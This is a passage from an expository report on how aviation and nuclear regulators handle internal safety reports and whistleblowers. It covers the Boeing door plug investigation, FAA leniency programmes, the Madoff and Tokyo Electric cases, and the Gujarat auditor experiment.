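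After the accident, the FAA audited the Renton factory. Fortune (2024) reported that Stan Deal, then head of Boeing's commercial airplane business, told staff that "the vast majority" of the violations the audit found involved workers not following approved procedures. He promised that Boeing would work with each of those employees to make sure they understood the instructions, which sounds much like the alerts that had already failed. He also promised weekly compliance checks and simpler procedures. The simpler procedures address the cause more directly, because workers are more likely to skip a record if they must read 50 pages to find out whether it is necessary.

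Fear may have kept some employees from reporting problems. HeraldNet's *Boeing's manufacturing woes long preceded door-panel blowout* describes evidence from the NTSB's hearing that employees worried about harsh penalties for perceived missteps, such as reassignment to a "cage". Most of the production staff the NTSB interviewed said they were comfortable raising concerns with their managers. But a door team leader did not believe the reporting systems were anonymous, and felt he had suffered reprisals as the company tried to find out who had opened the plug.

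Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, argued in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the In-Flight Separation* that Boeing and the FAA should have noticed the deficiencies and could have prevented the accident. She had the advantage of hindsight. Airlines found the bolts in place on every other MAX 9 they inspected, so this particular mistake was rare. Some of the 35 employees may have been complaining that the instruction was confusing, without seeing any danger. But Boeing could have recognized the problem without predicting that a door plug would fall off, because it had ample evidence that workers who remove parts without a record will sometimes fail to put them back.

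### Why the FAA did not connect the reports

The FAA knew about the 16 violations and accepted Boeing's fix each time. Its inspectors also audited Renton 76 times between October 2022 and September 2023 and recorded 68 alleged violations. They did not specifically mention the removal instruction in any of these entries, although inspectors told the NTSB they knew about its history.

The FAA's systems made it hard to use that knowledge. The agency planned its audits with a tool that rated each factory's risk by factors such as production volume and the number of outside suppliers. Boeing's three main factories would always get the highest rating on those criteria, and that rating did not help inspectors decide what to look at inside them. None of the inspectors the NTSB interviewed knew how the tool identified areas of risk. The FAA also normally destroyed its enforcement records five years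 after closing a case, but problems with the instruction went back at least ten years.

Boeing's safety management system (SMS) did not fill the gap. Boeing had adopted it under a 2015 settlement with the FAA, but no regulation yet required manufacturers to have one, so the FAA had not begun surveillance of it. Most of the inspectors the NTSB interviewed had not been trained to oversee such a system.

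In August 2024, FAA official Brian Knaup told an NTSB hearing that his agency had found more problems with unauthorized removals, Lincoln Daily News reported.

### The NTSB's verdict

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the removal process consistently. It also found that the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning contributed.

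In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board made 11 new recommendations to the FAA. In the most important ones for internal reports, it asked the agency to rebuild its enforcement, audit-planning and record-keeping systems so that inspectors can spot recurring faults in a particular manufacturing process. The board also asked the FAA to keep records for longer than five years, convene an independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture, and train inspectors to check whether a company's earlier fixes worked.

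The NTSB also recommends that the FAA require a new plug design on aircraft already in service once the agency has certified it. Boeing and Spirit have added devices that hold the plug in place even without the bolts, and workers can't install the cabin wall panels until those devices are engaged. The bolts will also hang from cords when someone removes them, so a missing bolt is easy to see. The design protects passengers even when a worker forgets the paperwork and nobody reports it.

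The FAA first responded that it would carefully evaluate the recommendations and that it had already "fundamentally changed" how it oversees Boeing, according to CBS News' *"Multiple system failures" led to door plug flying off Alaska Airlines flight*. It had earlier agreed to act on similar recommendations from the inspector general, with target dates as late as March 31, 2028, so some of the work on tracking recurring faults may still be more than a year away.

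Boeing now allows only employees who have completed extra training to start a removal record, and it requires new members of the door team to perform each assigned task 10 times under supervision.

### Bickeboeller, Ewbank and Pierson

The mechanics at Renton reported problems with everyday work. Three Boeing employees in more senior jobs questioned larger decisions about suppliers, design and the pace of production, and later took their concerns to the Senate Commerce Committee.

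Martin Bickeboeller, a senior engineer, was responsible for checking that 787 suppliers built what Boeing had designed. In 2009, he filed internal complaints that parts on the design list for the wing were not always on the list the supplier built from, or on the wing itself. He says Boeing removed him from the 787 program and gave him poor performance reviews. In 2014, he went to the FAA, which substantiated his technical allegations and required Boeing to correct the problems. The 2020 reform law extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

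In 2019, after the second MAX crash, Curtis Ewbank, who worked on cockpit systems at Boeing, filed an internal ethics complaint about decisions made during the aircraft's development. He said that cost and the possible need for more pilot training had led managers to reject a system that would have calculated airspeed from other data to check the sensors. The 787 already had such a system, and Ewbank thought it might have helped detect the false angle-of-attack readings that triggered MCAS. Boeing said at the time that it had rigorous processes for considering employees' complaints and protecting their confidentiality, but this did not address his technical point.

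Ewbank told the Senate committee that flaws in the MAX's cockpit alerts were "creatively hidden or outright withheld" from the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that information about MCAS was scattered among many documents, which partly fits his claim but doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide the flaws. In December 2022, Congress required Boeing to equip the whole MAX fleet with a system that calculates the angle of attack from other data. The system is related to the one Ewbank had proposed, which suggests that his idea was technically reasonable but doesn't settle why managers turned it down.

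In June 2018, before either crash, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Renton, urged the head of the 737 program to pause production so that workers could catch up. The two men met, but Boeing kept the line running, and Pierson retired that summer. He told the committee that the factory was under "relentless schedule pressure", with too few skilled workers and an unusual number of defects. After the Lion Air crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive and then to its board.

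Boeing replied publicly in 2019 that it had taken his concerns seriously, but that he had not identified a specific defect. It also said that no authority investigating the crashes had found that factory conditions contributed to them. The main cause was the design of MCAS, which a slower production line would not have changed.

Pierson also counted 13 other safety incidents on new MAX aircraft, 11 of them in the five months between the crashes. He calculated that, at two a month, there would have been 42 more by December 2020 if the FAA had not grounded the plane:

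2 × 21 months = 42

This forecast is weak because it extends a trend from a few months and doesn't show whether other new airliners had fewer incidents or how serious these were.

The door plug accident involved a plane built in the same factory, which makes Pierson's general warning more credible, but conditions had changed by then. The NTSB emphasized the loss of experienced workers after Boeing cut production following the crashes and during the pandemic. One executive estimated that the share of 737 employees with more than 10 years' experience had fallen from almost half to between 25% and 30% in a decade. Boeing never assessed the risk of replacing so many experienced workers with newcomers. Pierson had also seen a shortage of skilled workers, but earlier and for partly different reasons.

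### Reports in return for leniency

People who make a mistake often know the most about it, but also have the most to lose by reporting it. Aviation regulators therefore promise not to punish some mistakes if the people or companies responsible report them. The FAA uses three main schemes.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Aviation Safety Action Program | Voluntary self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
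| Who reports? | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others | Employees of a participating company | The company |
| Who receives the report? | NASA | A committee of the company, the FAA and usually a union | The FAA office that oversees the company |
| What does the reporter gain? | No fine or license suspension, though the FAA can still record a violation | No FAA penalty and protection from company discipline | No fine |
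| What is excluded? | Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents | Crimes, drug or alcohol use, falsification and intentional disregard for safety | Deliberate violations and violations the FAA already knows about |

The first scheme grew out of a warning that stayed inside one airline. In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction and descended too early, narrowly missing a mountain. United warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

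The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. Its analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read each report and can call the person who sent it. They then remove the names and other identifying details, add a selection of reports to a public database, and send alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names still attached.

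Someone who broke a rule by accident can avoid a penalty only if they send in the report within 10 days and the FAA has not found them to have committed another violation in the previous five years. They keep a receipt from NASA as proof that they sent the report.

NASA has received more than two million reports, and by the late 2010s about 100,000 were arriving each year. That volume suggests people trust the system, or at least value the immunity, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports about a hazard is also a poor guide to how common it is, because people choose what to report. NASA can only warn others about a hazard, not order an airline to fix it, and once it has removed the names from a report, nobody can ask the reporter another question.

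The Aviation Safety Action Program, which began with a few airlines in the 1990s, is better suited to fixing a particular problem. If a mechanic reports that he left out a latch, one representative each from the company, the FAA and usually his union decide together whether to accept the report. If they do, they can recommend retraining him or changing the instructions. His manager can't quietly drop the report, because the FAA and the union have also seen it.

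Supporters say the program's main benefit is that it reveals mistakes the FAA would otherwise not hear about. But in 2009 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was not getting the full benefit. The agency's limited access to the airlines' data made it hard to look for national trends, and vague rules risked turning the program into an amnesty. The program also depends on trust between the company and the union. American Airlines' program for pilots lapsed in 2008 because the two sides could not agree on protection from discipline, though they later revived it.

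By 2024, Boeing had such an agreement with the FAA and the machinists' union in Washington state, but it didn't cover all of Boeing's sites or employees. The FAA's expert panel recommended extending it to every site. That would address several of the weaknesses the panel found in Speak Up, since people outside the employee's reporting line would see each report. But it might not have prevented the door plug accident, because whoever closed the plug may not have known that anything was wrong and so would have had nothing to report, even with a promise of leniency.

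Under self-disclosure, the company itself receives the leniency, so the conditions are stricter. The company must tell the FAA promptly, stop the violation as soon as it discovers it, and fix the cause so that the violation doesn't recur. In return, the FAA does not impose a penalty. The NTSB notes that one aim is to encourage companies to audit themselves. Companies have less reason to look for faults if they expect a fine for each one they find.

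Under this bargain, a company can receive leniency repeatedly for the same fault if the regulator doesn't check that its fixes have worked. Boeing made nine disclosures to the FAA about violations involving removed parts. The FAA accepted the company's fixes, but the problem came back.

### Southwest's uninspected aircraft

An FAA supervisor let Southwest Airlines use a self-disclosure to protect a violation that was still going on. After cracks appeared in older Boeing 737s, the FAA required airlines to inspect parts of the fuselage regularly. The danger was well known. In 1988, the top of an Aloha Airlines 737 had torn off in flight because of fatigue cracks, killing a flight attendant.

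On March 15, 2007, Southwest told the FAA that it had missed some of these inspections on 46 aircraft. It should have grounded the aircraft until it had inspected them, but it kept flying them for another eight days, with the knowledge of the FAA supervisor who oversaw its maintenance. The inspector general later counted 1,451 flights in that period, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. When Southwest did inspect the aircraft, it found cracks in several of them.

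The supervisor had encouraged Southwest to use the self-disclosure program and accepted its report, even though the violation had not stopped. The FAA had already accepted several disclosures from Southwest about missed safety directives. The airline's contact with the FAA on such matters was a former FAA inspector who had worked for the same supervisor.

Two FAA inspectors, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, objected. Boutris had been raising concerns about Southwest's maintenance records for years. By April 2007, an internal FAA review had confirmed that the supervisor let the aircraft keep flying, but the agency did not begin enforcement against Southwest until that November. The two inspectors took the matter to Congress and testified at a House hearing in April 2008. Their internal reports had stalled much as an employee's might at Boeing, but in this case the regulator failed to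 act.

Southwest said passengers had never been in danger. It had found the missed inspections itself, they covered only a small part of the fuselage, and Boeing agreed it was safe to keep flying while the airline caught up. Southwest may have been right about the risk, since nobody was hurt. But the FAA's order did not allow the airline and a friendly supervisor to decide between themselves whether the planes could keep flying. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

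### The checks that followed

The FAA changed its procedures so that senior officials at the airline and the agency would know about each disclosure. In 2012, Congress required FAA inspectors to verify that airlines were fixing the underlying cause of a disclosed violation, and that neither the airline nor an inspector had already found a violation with the same cause. A supervisor must then review the inspector's decision. Congress also imposed a two-year ban on former inspectors representing an airline in dealings with the FAA if they had recently overseen that airline.

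The second review would have helped only partly at Southwest. An ordinary inspector, perhaps Boutris, would have reviewed the disclosure first, but a supervisor would still have made the final decision. The inspector general had also recommended periodically moving supervisors between offices, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its resident inspectors, but the FAA declined.

Checking for earlier violations with the same cause looks more useful, because it would force the FAA to notice when a company keeps disclosing the same problem. But the 2012 law applies this check to airlines, not manufacturers. Boeing's repeated disclosures about removed parts are the kind of pattern the check was meant to catch, and in 2025 the NTSB recommended that the FAA build systems that would let its inspectors catch such patterns at manufacturers too.

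## What do regulators do with whistleblowers' reports?

A whistleblower can tell a regulator something that the company chose not to disclose. The regulator then has to find out whether the report is true, usually without revealing who sent it, and get the company to fix whatever is wrong. Regulators have failed at each of these tasks. US financial regulators did not understand a warning about the largest investment fraud on record, and Japan's nuclear regulator gave its informant's name to the company he had accused. The FAA confirmed a Boeing engineer's complaint, but seven years later he filed another about repeat violations.

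Handling a report usually takes six steps:

1. **Intake:** someone at the agency records the concern and asks for details that others can check.
2. **Protection of identity:** the agency limits who learns the whistleblower's name.
3. **Triage:** staff judge how dangerous the problem would be if the report were true, and decide who should look into it.
4. **Investigation:** inspectors examine equipment and records, interview people or question the company.
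5. **Finding:** the agency decides whether it has substantiated the report, meaning confirmed it in whole or in part.
6. **Feedback:** the agency tells the whistleblower what it found, which gives them a chance to point out mistakes.

### Why triage needs experts

Anyone can see that a mechanic's report of a missing latch on a cargo door might be serious. But if an engineer reports that the company tested the latches only at room temperature, the investigator has to know how metal and seals behave at minus 50 degrees to tell whether the omission is dangerous or a technicality. The investigator also has to know which test records to ask for and whether the company's explanation makes sense.

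Harry Markopolos had this problem with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. His employer, a Boston investment firm that wanted to compete with the financier Bernard Madoff, asked him to work out how Madoff earned such steady returns. Markopolos concluded that the returns were impossible. Madoff said he bought shares in large companies, along with options, contracts that would limit his losses if prices fell. A fund run that way should still have lost money in some months, but Madoff reported hardly any losses. Protecting so much money would also have taken more options than existed on the exchange.

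Markopolos first wrote to the SEC about Madoff in 2000. In 2005, he sent a much longer memo listing about 30 warning signs. A member of the Boston office who had worked in the investment industry took him seriously, but the New York office gave the case to staff with little experience of this kind of fraud. They closed it in January 2008 without finding fraud. Madoff confessed that December. His clients' statements showed about $65 billion in investments that did not exist.

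The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. The staff did not verify his trades with an independent party in any of them. They could have asked the clearinghouse that keeps records of share ownership whether Madoff held the shares he claimed to. An investigator has to know that this record exists and would settle the question, but doesn't need advanced mathematics to check it.

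### How the nuclear regulator handles a report

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has unusually detailed rules for handling whistleblowers' reports in its *Management of Allegations* (2024). The NRC calls a report an allegation until it has established whether the claim is valid, and sets no minimum standard of evidence for accepting one. Any NRC employee who receives an allegation, or notices one on television or social media, should pass it to a coordinator within five days.

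An NRC review board of at least three people normally meets within 30 days to decide how serious the problem could be and who should examine it. The whistleblower should also get a letter within 30 days restating the concerns, so they can correct any misunderstanding early. If technical questions are still open after six months, the board generally meets again, and then about every four months. The agency aims to finish simple cases within six months, according to its *Backgrounder on Allegations*. It can't close a case until staff have judged each concern or decided that they have too little information to do so.

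The NRC gives a whistleblower's name only to staff who need it. Inspectors can look into a concern without telling the company that anyone complained, and the resident inspectors at a plant learn about open allegations there but not who made them. But the NRC does not promise secrecy, and may have to reveal a name to deal with an urgent danger, obey a court or pursue deliberate wrongdoing. It always reveals the name when it investigates retaliation, because it can't ask a company why it fired someone without naming that person.

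The most disputed part of the process is the NRC's practice of asking the company to investigate itself. The NRC prefers to do this whenever it is "possible and appropriate", because the company is responsible for safety and can reach its own staff and equipment quickly. Except in an emergency, the agency generally doesn't send the company a request that could identify the whistleblower or compromise an investigation, or that the accused managers would receive. When the company replies, NRC staff should verify at least part of the answer themselves.

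The practice of referring allegations to companies failed in 2007, after a former security manager wrote to the NRC that guards were sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC passed the allegation to the plant's operator, which found nothing. A guard then filmed his colleagues asleep, and a television station broadcast the video. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2010) cites a review of lessons from the agency's handling of allegations about inattentive guards. In 2009, the watchdog group POGO objected that NRC policy still told staff to refer "as many allegations as possible" to companies. The policy is now worded more cautiously, but the NRC still prefers to refer allegations to companies.

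### The informant at Tokyo Electric Power

Kei Sugaoka's case shows why those exceptions matter. Sugaoka had inspected reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant for General Electric, a contractor to the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power. In 2000, he told the Japanese government that Tokyo Electric had hidden cracks in a steam dryer, which removes moisture from a reactor's steam, and had falsified the inspection record.

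The regulator gave Sugaoka's name to Tokyo Electric Power, even though Japan had just passed a law to protect nuclear whistleblowers. It also left the company to investigate the accusation, which the company denied. The regulator did not make the matter public until August 2002, after General Electric had begun to cooperate. By then it knew of 29 suspected cases of falsification at three plants. Some involved cracks in the shroud around a reactor's core, a more serious problem than the one Sugaoka had reported. The company's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection.

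Sugaoka had accused the company of falsifying its own records, so the company should not have investigated the accusation itself. The regulator also did not need to reveal his name, since inspectors could have examined the dryer on a routine visit.

### What the nuclear figures show

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. One allegation often contains several concerns. Over five years, the agency substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of radioactive material, such as fuel factories and hospitals. The 2024 shares were lower, at 18% and 39%, but some cases were still open.

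Claims of retaliation were less successful. About 41% of those made by reactor workers in 2024 included enough facts to warrant investigation. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the 2024 claims, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of those that had closed, 83% ended because the worker withdrew. Workers may withdraw partly because the NRC can punish the employer but can't restore their jobs or lost wages. To recover those, a worker has to file a separate complaint with the Department of Labor within 180 days.

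The number of allegations can be a warning. Workers at the typical nuclear site made three in 2024, but those at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida made 20, up from four the year before. The 12 people NRC inspectors interviewed in engineering, maintenance and two other departments felt free to raise concerns. But a separate team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that senior managers' behavior had left most operators unwilling to take a nuclear safety concern to their superiors. If the NRC had done only the first set of interviews, it would have missed the problem.

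The plant's total fell to three in 2025, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. Follow-up inspectors had found no new problems, so working conditions had probably improved, but the count would also fall if operators lost faith in the NRC. A sharp rise can be ambiguous too. Allegations from workers at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois rose from three to 11 in 2024, but inspectors who heard from 179 people there judged that workers were comfortable raising concerns.

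### When the regulator's own experts disagree

The NRC handles disagreements among its own staff separately from allegations against companies. An employee who objects to a draft decision can refuse to sign it and attach written reasons, which managers must answer. If the agency has already decided, the employee can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel that includes one of the employee's nominees then reviews the technical argument, and the employee can appeal the result.

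In 2013, Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this route to argue that the NRC had not properly applied its earthquake rules to a newly discovered fault nearby. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. The people who judged his case worked for the agency he was criticizing, so an independent body might have treated him differently, but the agency did have to answer his argument in writing.

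By contrast, FAA engineer Joe Jacobsen raised his concerns about the 737 MAX in conversation. After the first crash, he told three managers that MCAS had a design flaw, according to *Senate Whistleblower Report* (Taddonio, 2021). He said they were skeptical and thought the pilots should have been able to intervene. If he had objected in writing, they might still have rejected his objection, but someone would have had to record their reasons.

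FAA employees can also go to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an independent federal agency that can require the FAA to investigate and report back. An FAA medical officer told OSC about a shortage of doctors to review the medical certificates of pilots and air traffic controllers. OSC's *Whistleblower disclosure highlights FAA medical certification backlogs and airspace safety concerns* (2026) reports that hundreds of people may have held certificates while medically unfit to fly. The FAA investigated in 2023 and took corrective action, which OSC praised, but OSC did not publicize the case until May 2026.

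### One aviation complaint, two agencies

In aviation, separate agencies handle a whistleblower's safety report and any retaliation for making it. If our mechanic reports the missing latch and her employer fires her, the FAA can investigate the latch, while the Department of Labor's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates the firing.

Congress created this arrangement in 2000 in a law known as AIR21, which covered airlines and their contractors. The mechanic has 90 days to complain to OSHA. She has to show that her safety report contributed to her firing. She does not have to prove that the aircraft was unsafe, as long as she reasonably believed the company had broken a safety rule. The company can still win if it presents clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. If she wins, OSHA can order the company to reinstate her and pay her lost wages.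 Either side can then ask for a hearing before a judge.

AIR21 did not originally name aircraft manufacturers, so to be protected, a manufacturer's employees had to argue that their company counted as an airline's contractor. The 2020 reform law extended protection to employees of manufacturers and their suppliers, partly in response to the whistleblowers who had spoken to the Senate Commerce Committee.

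The split lets each agency do what it knows best, because an FAA engineer has no special skill in judging whether a dismissal was fair. But a whistleblower can be right about the aircraft and still lose the employment case, or the reverse. Retaliation cases can also take years. The law gives OSHA 60 days to investigate, but John Barnett, a former Boeing quality manager, filed a complaint in 2017 that was still unresolved when he died in 2024.

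The FAA substantiates a much smaller share of complaints than the NRC. Malone, in *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers*, analyzed the agency's reports to Congress for the Seattle Times. The FAA received 728 complaints about aircraft safety from 2020 through 2023. It dismissed nearly four in ten before gathering facts, and found violations in 8.5% of the total:

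728 × 0.085 ≈ 62 complaints

If 40% of complaints were dismissed early, about 437 went further, and the FAA found violations in roughly 14% of those. According to AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*, the FAA disputed parts of this analysis and said it investigates more complaints than the article suggested.

Some early dismissals are reasonable, because the complaint repeats one already under investigation or contains too little information to check. But the FAA also rejects complaints from its whistleblower program if it sees no threat to the person's job. That seems a poor way to screen for safety, because employees whose jobs are not at risk can also notice dangerous faults.

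Critics also question the program's independence. Tom Devine, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, told Malone that he advises clients to avoid the program and that the FAA's administrator has the final say over its investigations. The FAA replied that the law forbids the administrator from blocking an investigation. In *Air travel could be much safer with an aviation whistleblower program*, Inman and Kosak (2022) call for a new FAA office that would also pay rewards, as the car safety regulator can.

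The workload can grow quickly. The FAA received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing between January 5, 2024, the day of the door plug accident, and the end of May, up from 11 in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg News' *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). Employees who already had concerns probably decided that someone would now listen, since conditions at Boeing can't have become eleven times worse in five months.

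### Confirmed, then repeated

Martin Bickeboeller's case shows what can go wrong after a regulator agrees with a whistleblower. In 2009, he reported internally at Boeing that 787 parts were mismatched, including wings from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan and fuselage sections from Alenia Aermacchi in Italy.

The FAA had reason to expect these problems, because in 2008 it had found "several systemic" problems with Boeing's control of suppliers and said that Boeing had to address them before it could add the 787 to its production certificate. Bickeboeller says he was removed from the program when his findings threatened that approval, which the FAA granted in August 2011.

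His 2014 complaint, which the FAA substantiated, concerned continuing problems with parts from Alenia. In January 2020, he told staff of the Senate Commerce Committee that neither Boeing nor the FAA had adequately dealt with the problems, even though the agency had required corrections. In October 2021, he filed another complaint asking the FAA to take enforcement action over repeat violations.

By then, other evidence suggested that Boeing still had trouble controlling suppliers. Alenia's parent company, now called Leonardo, had used the wrong titanium alloy in fittings on more than 450 Boeing 787s. Two of the planes had faulty fittings next to each other, which the FAA considered potentially unsafe, and they stayed on the ground until the parts were replaced. According to an FAA memo, Leonardo relied on mechanics to inspect their own work, with little or no oversight by quality inspectors.

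The alloy fault was the same kind of failure that Bickeboeller had reported in 2009, because the part on the aircraft differed from the design. It was not the same fault, so it doesn't prove that the FAA ignored him. A regulator that has substantiated a complaint can check the company's next few deliveries for similar faults and ask the whistleblower whether the fix is working. Bickeboeller, for example, still worked at Boeing and knew where to look for such faults.

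### The Boeing and Spirit whistleblowers of 2024

Several current and former employees of Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems drew wide attention after the door plug accident, though some had first complained years earlier. Some of their claims have much more support than others.

| Whistleblower | Main claim | What has support | What remains disputed or unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Barnett, Boeing | The 787 factory in South Carolina lost track of defective parts | In 2017, the FAA found that at least 53 such parts were missing | Whether Boeing retaliated against him |
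| Joshua Dean, Spirit | Managers ignored badly drilled holes in a bulkhead of the 737 MAX | Boeing and Spirit disclosed a problem with such holes in August 2023 | Whether Spirit fired him for speaking up or, as it told him, for missing other flaws |
| Sam Salehpour, Boeing | Boeing did not properly fill gaps between 787 fuselage sections | The FAA knew of problems with the gaps by 2019 and later ordered repeated inspections | Whether the gaps shorten the aircraft's safe life |
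| Sam Mohawk, Boeing | The 737 factory lost defective parts, and some may be on aircraft | Boeing said his report was useful | Boeing found no defective parts on aircraft and rejected his safety claims |
| Santiago Paredes, Spirit | Supervisors sent flawed 737 MAX fuselages to Boeing | An FAA audit found quality failures at Spirit | His specific account, on which Spirit declined to comment |

Salehpour's claim is the hardest to classify as true or false, because he was right that Boeing had broken its own specifications, but the evidence does not support grounding the 787. Whitaker (2024), then the FAA's administrator, gave the agency's position to the Senate in *FAA Oversight of Boeing's Broken Safety Culture*. After reports of problems with shims, the thin pieces that fill such gaps, the FAA made Boeing review its practices in 2019. Engineers then found that the faulty joints were much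 stronger than the rules require, so there was no immediate danger. The FAA still ordered inspections throughout the aircraft's life in case damage builds up.

Boeing told Malone that it had investigated the whistleblowers' claims over several years and found that none of those about airplane safety were valid, but it acknowledged that some claims had led to improvements in its factories. Both statements can be true if Boeing counts a broken procedure as a safety problem only when it can show a danger to the aircraft. Bickeboeller had criticized this attitude in 2021, and the door plug accident, which began with a missing record, supports his criticism.

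The FAA's audit after that accident also gives some support to the whistleblowers' general complaint, though it did not test each whistleblower's account. In *Senate Hearing 118-730*, the committee's chair cited news reports that the FAA had found 97 failures to meet its standards at Boeing and 21 at Spirit.

Mohawk's and Paredes's experiences also raise a concern about confidentiality. Mohawk's lawyer said Boeing passed his internal report to the managers he had complained about. Paredes said someone at Spirit called his new employer to warn that it had a "mole". Spirit also declined to comment on this.

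Barnett died by suicide in March 2024, and his lawyer, a close friend and the note he left pointed to the strain of his case. Dean died of an infection 52 days later. Neither death is evidence for or against what the men reported, though their deaths prompted conspiracy theories.

### Are most whistleblowers mistaken?

Companies and some officials object that many reports are mistaken or come from people with a grudge. The numbers partly support this objection. The NRC does not substantiate most of the concerns it receives about reactors, and the FAA finds no violation in more than 90% of complaints. An agency that treated every report as true would waste inspectors' time and harm innocent people.

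But an unsubstantiated report is not necessarily false. Sometimes the agency has too little information to decide, and sometimes it investigates badly. For eight years, the SEC could have counted Markopolos's warnings as unsubstantiated. The share that an agency substantiates depends both on how many reports are true and on how good the agency is at confirming them. Suppose that 30% of reports are true. An agency that confirms three-quarters of the true ones will substantiate

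0.30 × 0.75 ≈ 23%

of all reports, while an agency that confirms only three in ten will substantiate

0.30 × 0.30 = 9%

Although the assumptions are invented, these figures are close to the NRC's for reactors and the FAA's. The FAA may simply receive weaker complaints. The NRC also counts individual concerns, while the FAA counts complaints that led to a finding of a violation. The low FAA figure therefore can't show that whistleblowers are usually wrong or that the FAA is ignoring them.

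A whistleblower's motive is a poor guide to whether a technical claim is true. Markopolos worked for a competitor of Madoff's, and SEC staff suspected that he wanted a reward. General Electric had laid Sugaoka off before he wrote to the Japanese government. Richard Kucera was in a dispute with GE Aviation over his own performance when he reported undue pressure. A grudge may lead someone to exaggerate, but this matters less when an inspector can check the claim directly, for example by counting the latches on a door, than when the only evidence is that person's word.

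An agency's mistakes are probably hardest to notice in the reports it dismisses early, because nobody looks at them again. The agency could estimate how many it wrongly dismisses by having engineers who were not involved in the first decision review a random sample. If the FAA had done this with 50 of the roughly 290 complaints it dismissed before gathering facts, and the engineers had found good reason to investigate ten, it could have estimated that about a fifth of its early dismissals were doubtful.

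## What do experiments and statistics show about inspectors and whistleblowers?

Most of the evidence so far comes from investigations that began after something had gone wrong. Investigators can trace how bolts came to be missing from one aircraft's door plug, but they don't investigate the thousands of aircraft that left the factory with every bolt in place. Case histories therefore can't show how often an oversight arrangement works, or whether changing it would help.

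A few researchers have compared large numbers of inspections or whistleblowers, mostly in pollution, factory working conditions and corporate fraud. The best of these studies, a randomized experiment in India, found that inspectors reported much more honestly when the companies no longer chose or paid them and someone else rechecked their work. The evidence on whistleblowers is weaker. It suggests that employees uncover more fraud where the law rewards them for doing so, but most of it can't separate cause from effect.

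### How the Gujarat experiment worked

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must have an auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Before the experiment, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as European device makers choose and pay a notified body. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

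These safeguards were not enough. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Auditors were probably inventing some of the readings.

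The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They picked about half of the plants at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
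3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Each change would probably have done much less without the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known to be lenient would get more work. If nobody rechecked the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing them. If the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements, an honest auditor would lose money.

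### What the auditors and the plants did

Toward the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked plants that had stayed in the old system, without telling the auditors. This let them compare what auditors reported with what the plants emitted.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. Auditors reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously low. Only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that band.

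Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 28.8 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. The new system reduced that gap by 23.4 points:

23.4 ÷ 28.8 ≈ 81%

About four-fifths of the false reports of compliance disappeared. Some firms audited plants under both systems in the same year, and they too reported more violations under the new system, so better auditors joining the scheme can't fully explain the change.

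About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28%.

Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could be chance. How the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. It ordered or threatened closure or a power cut in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants just over the limit therefore risked little from an honest report. The FAA had a similar problem with Boeing's unrecorded removals. It learned of 16 violations and accepted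 the company's fix each time.

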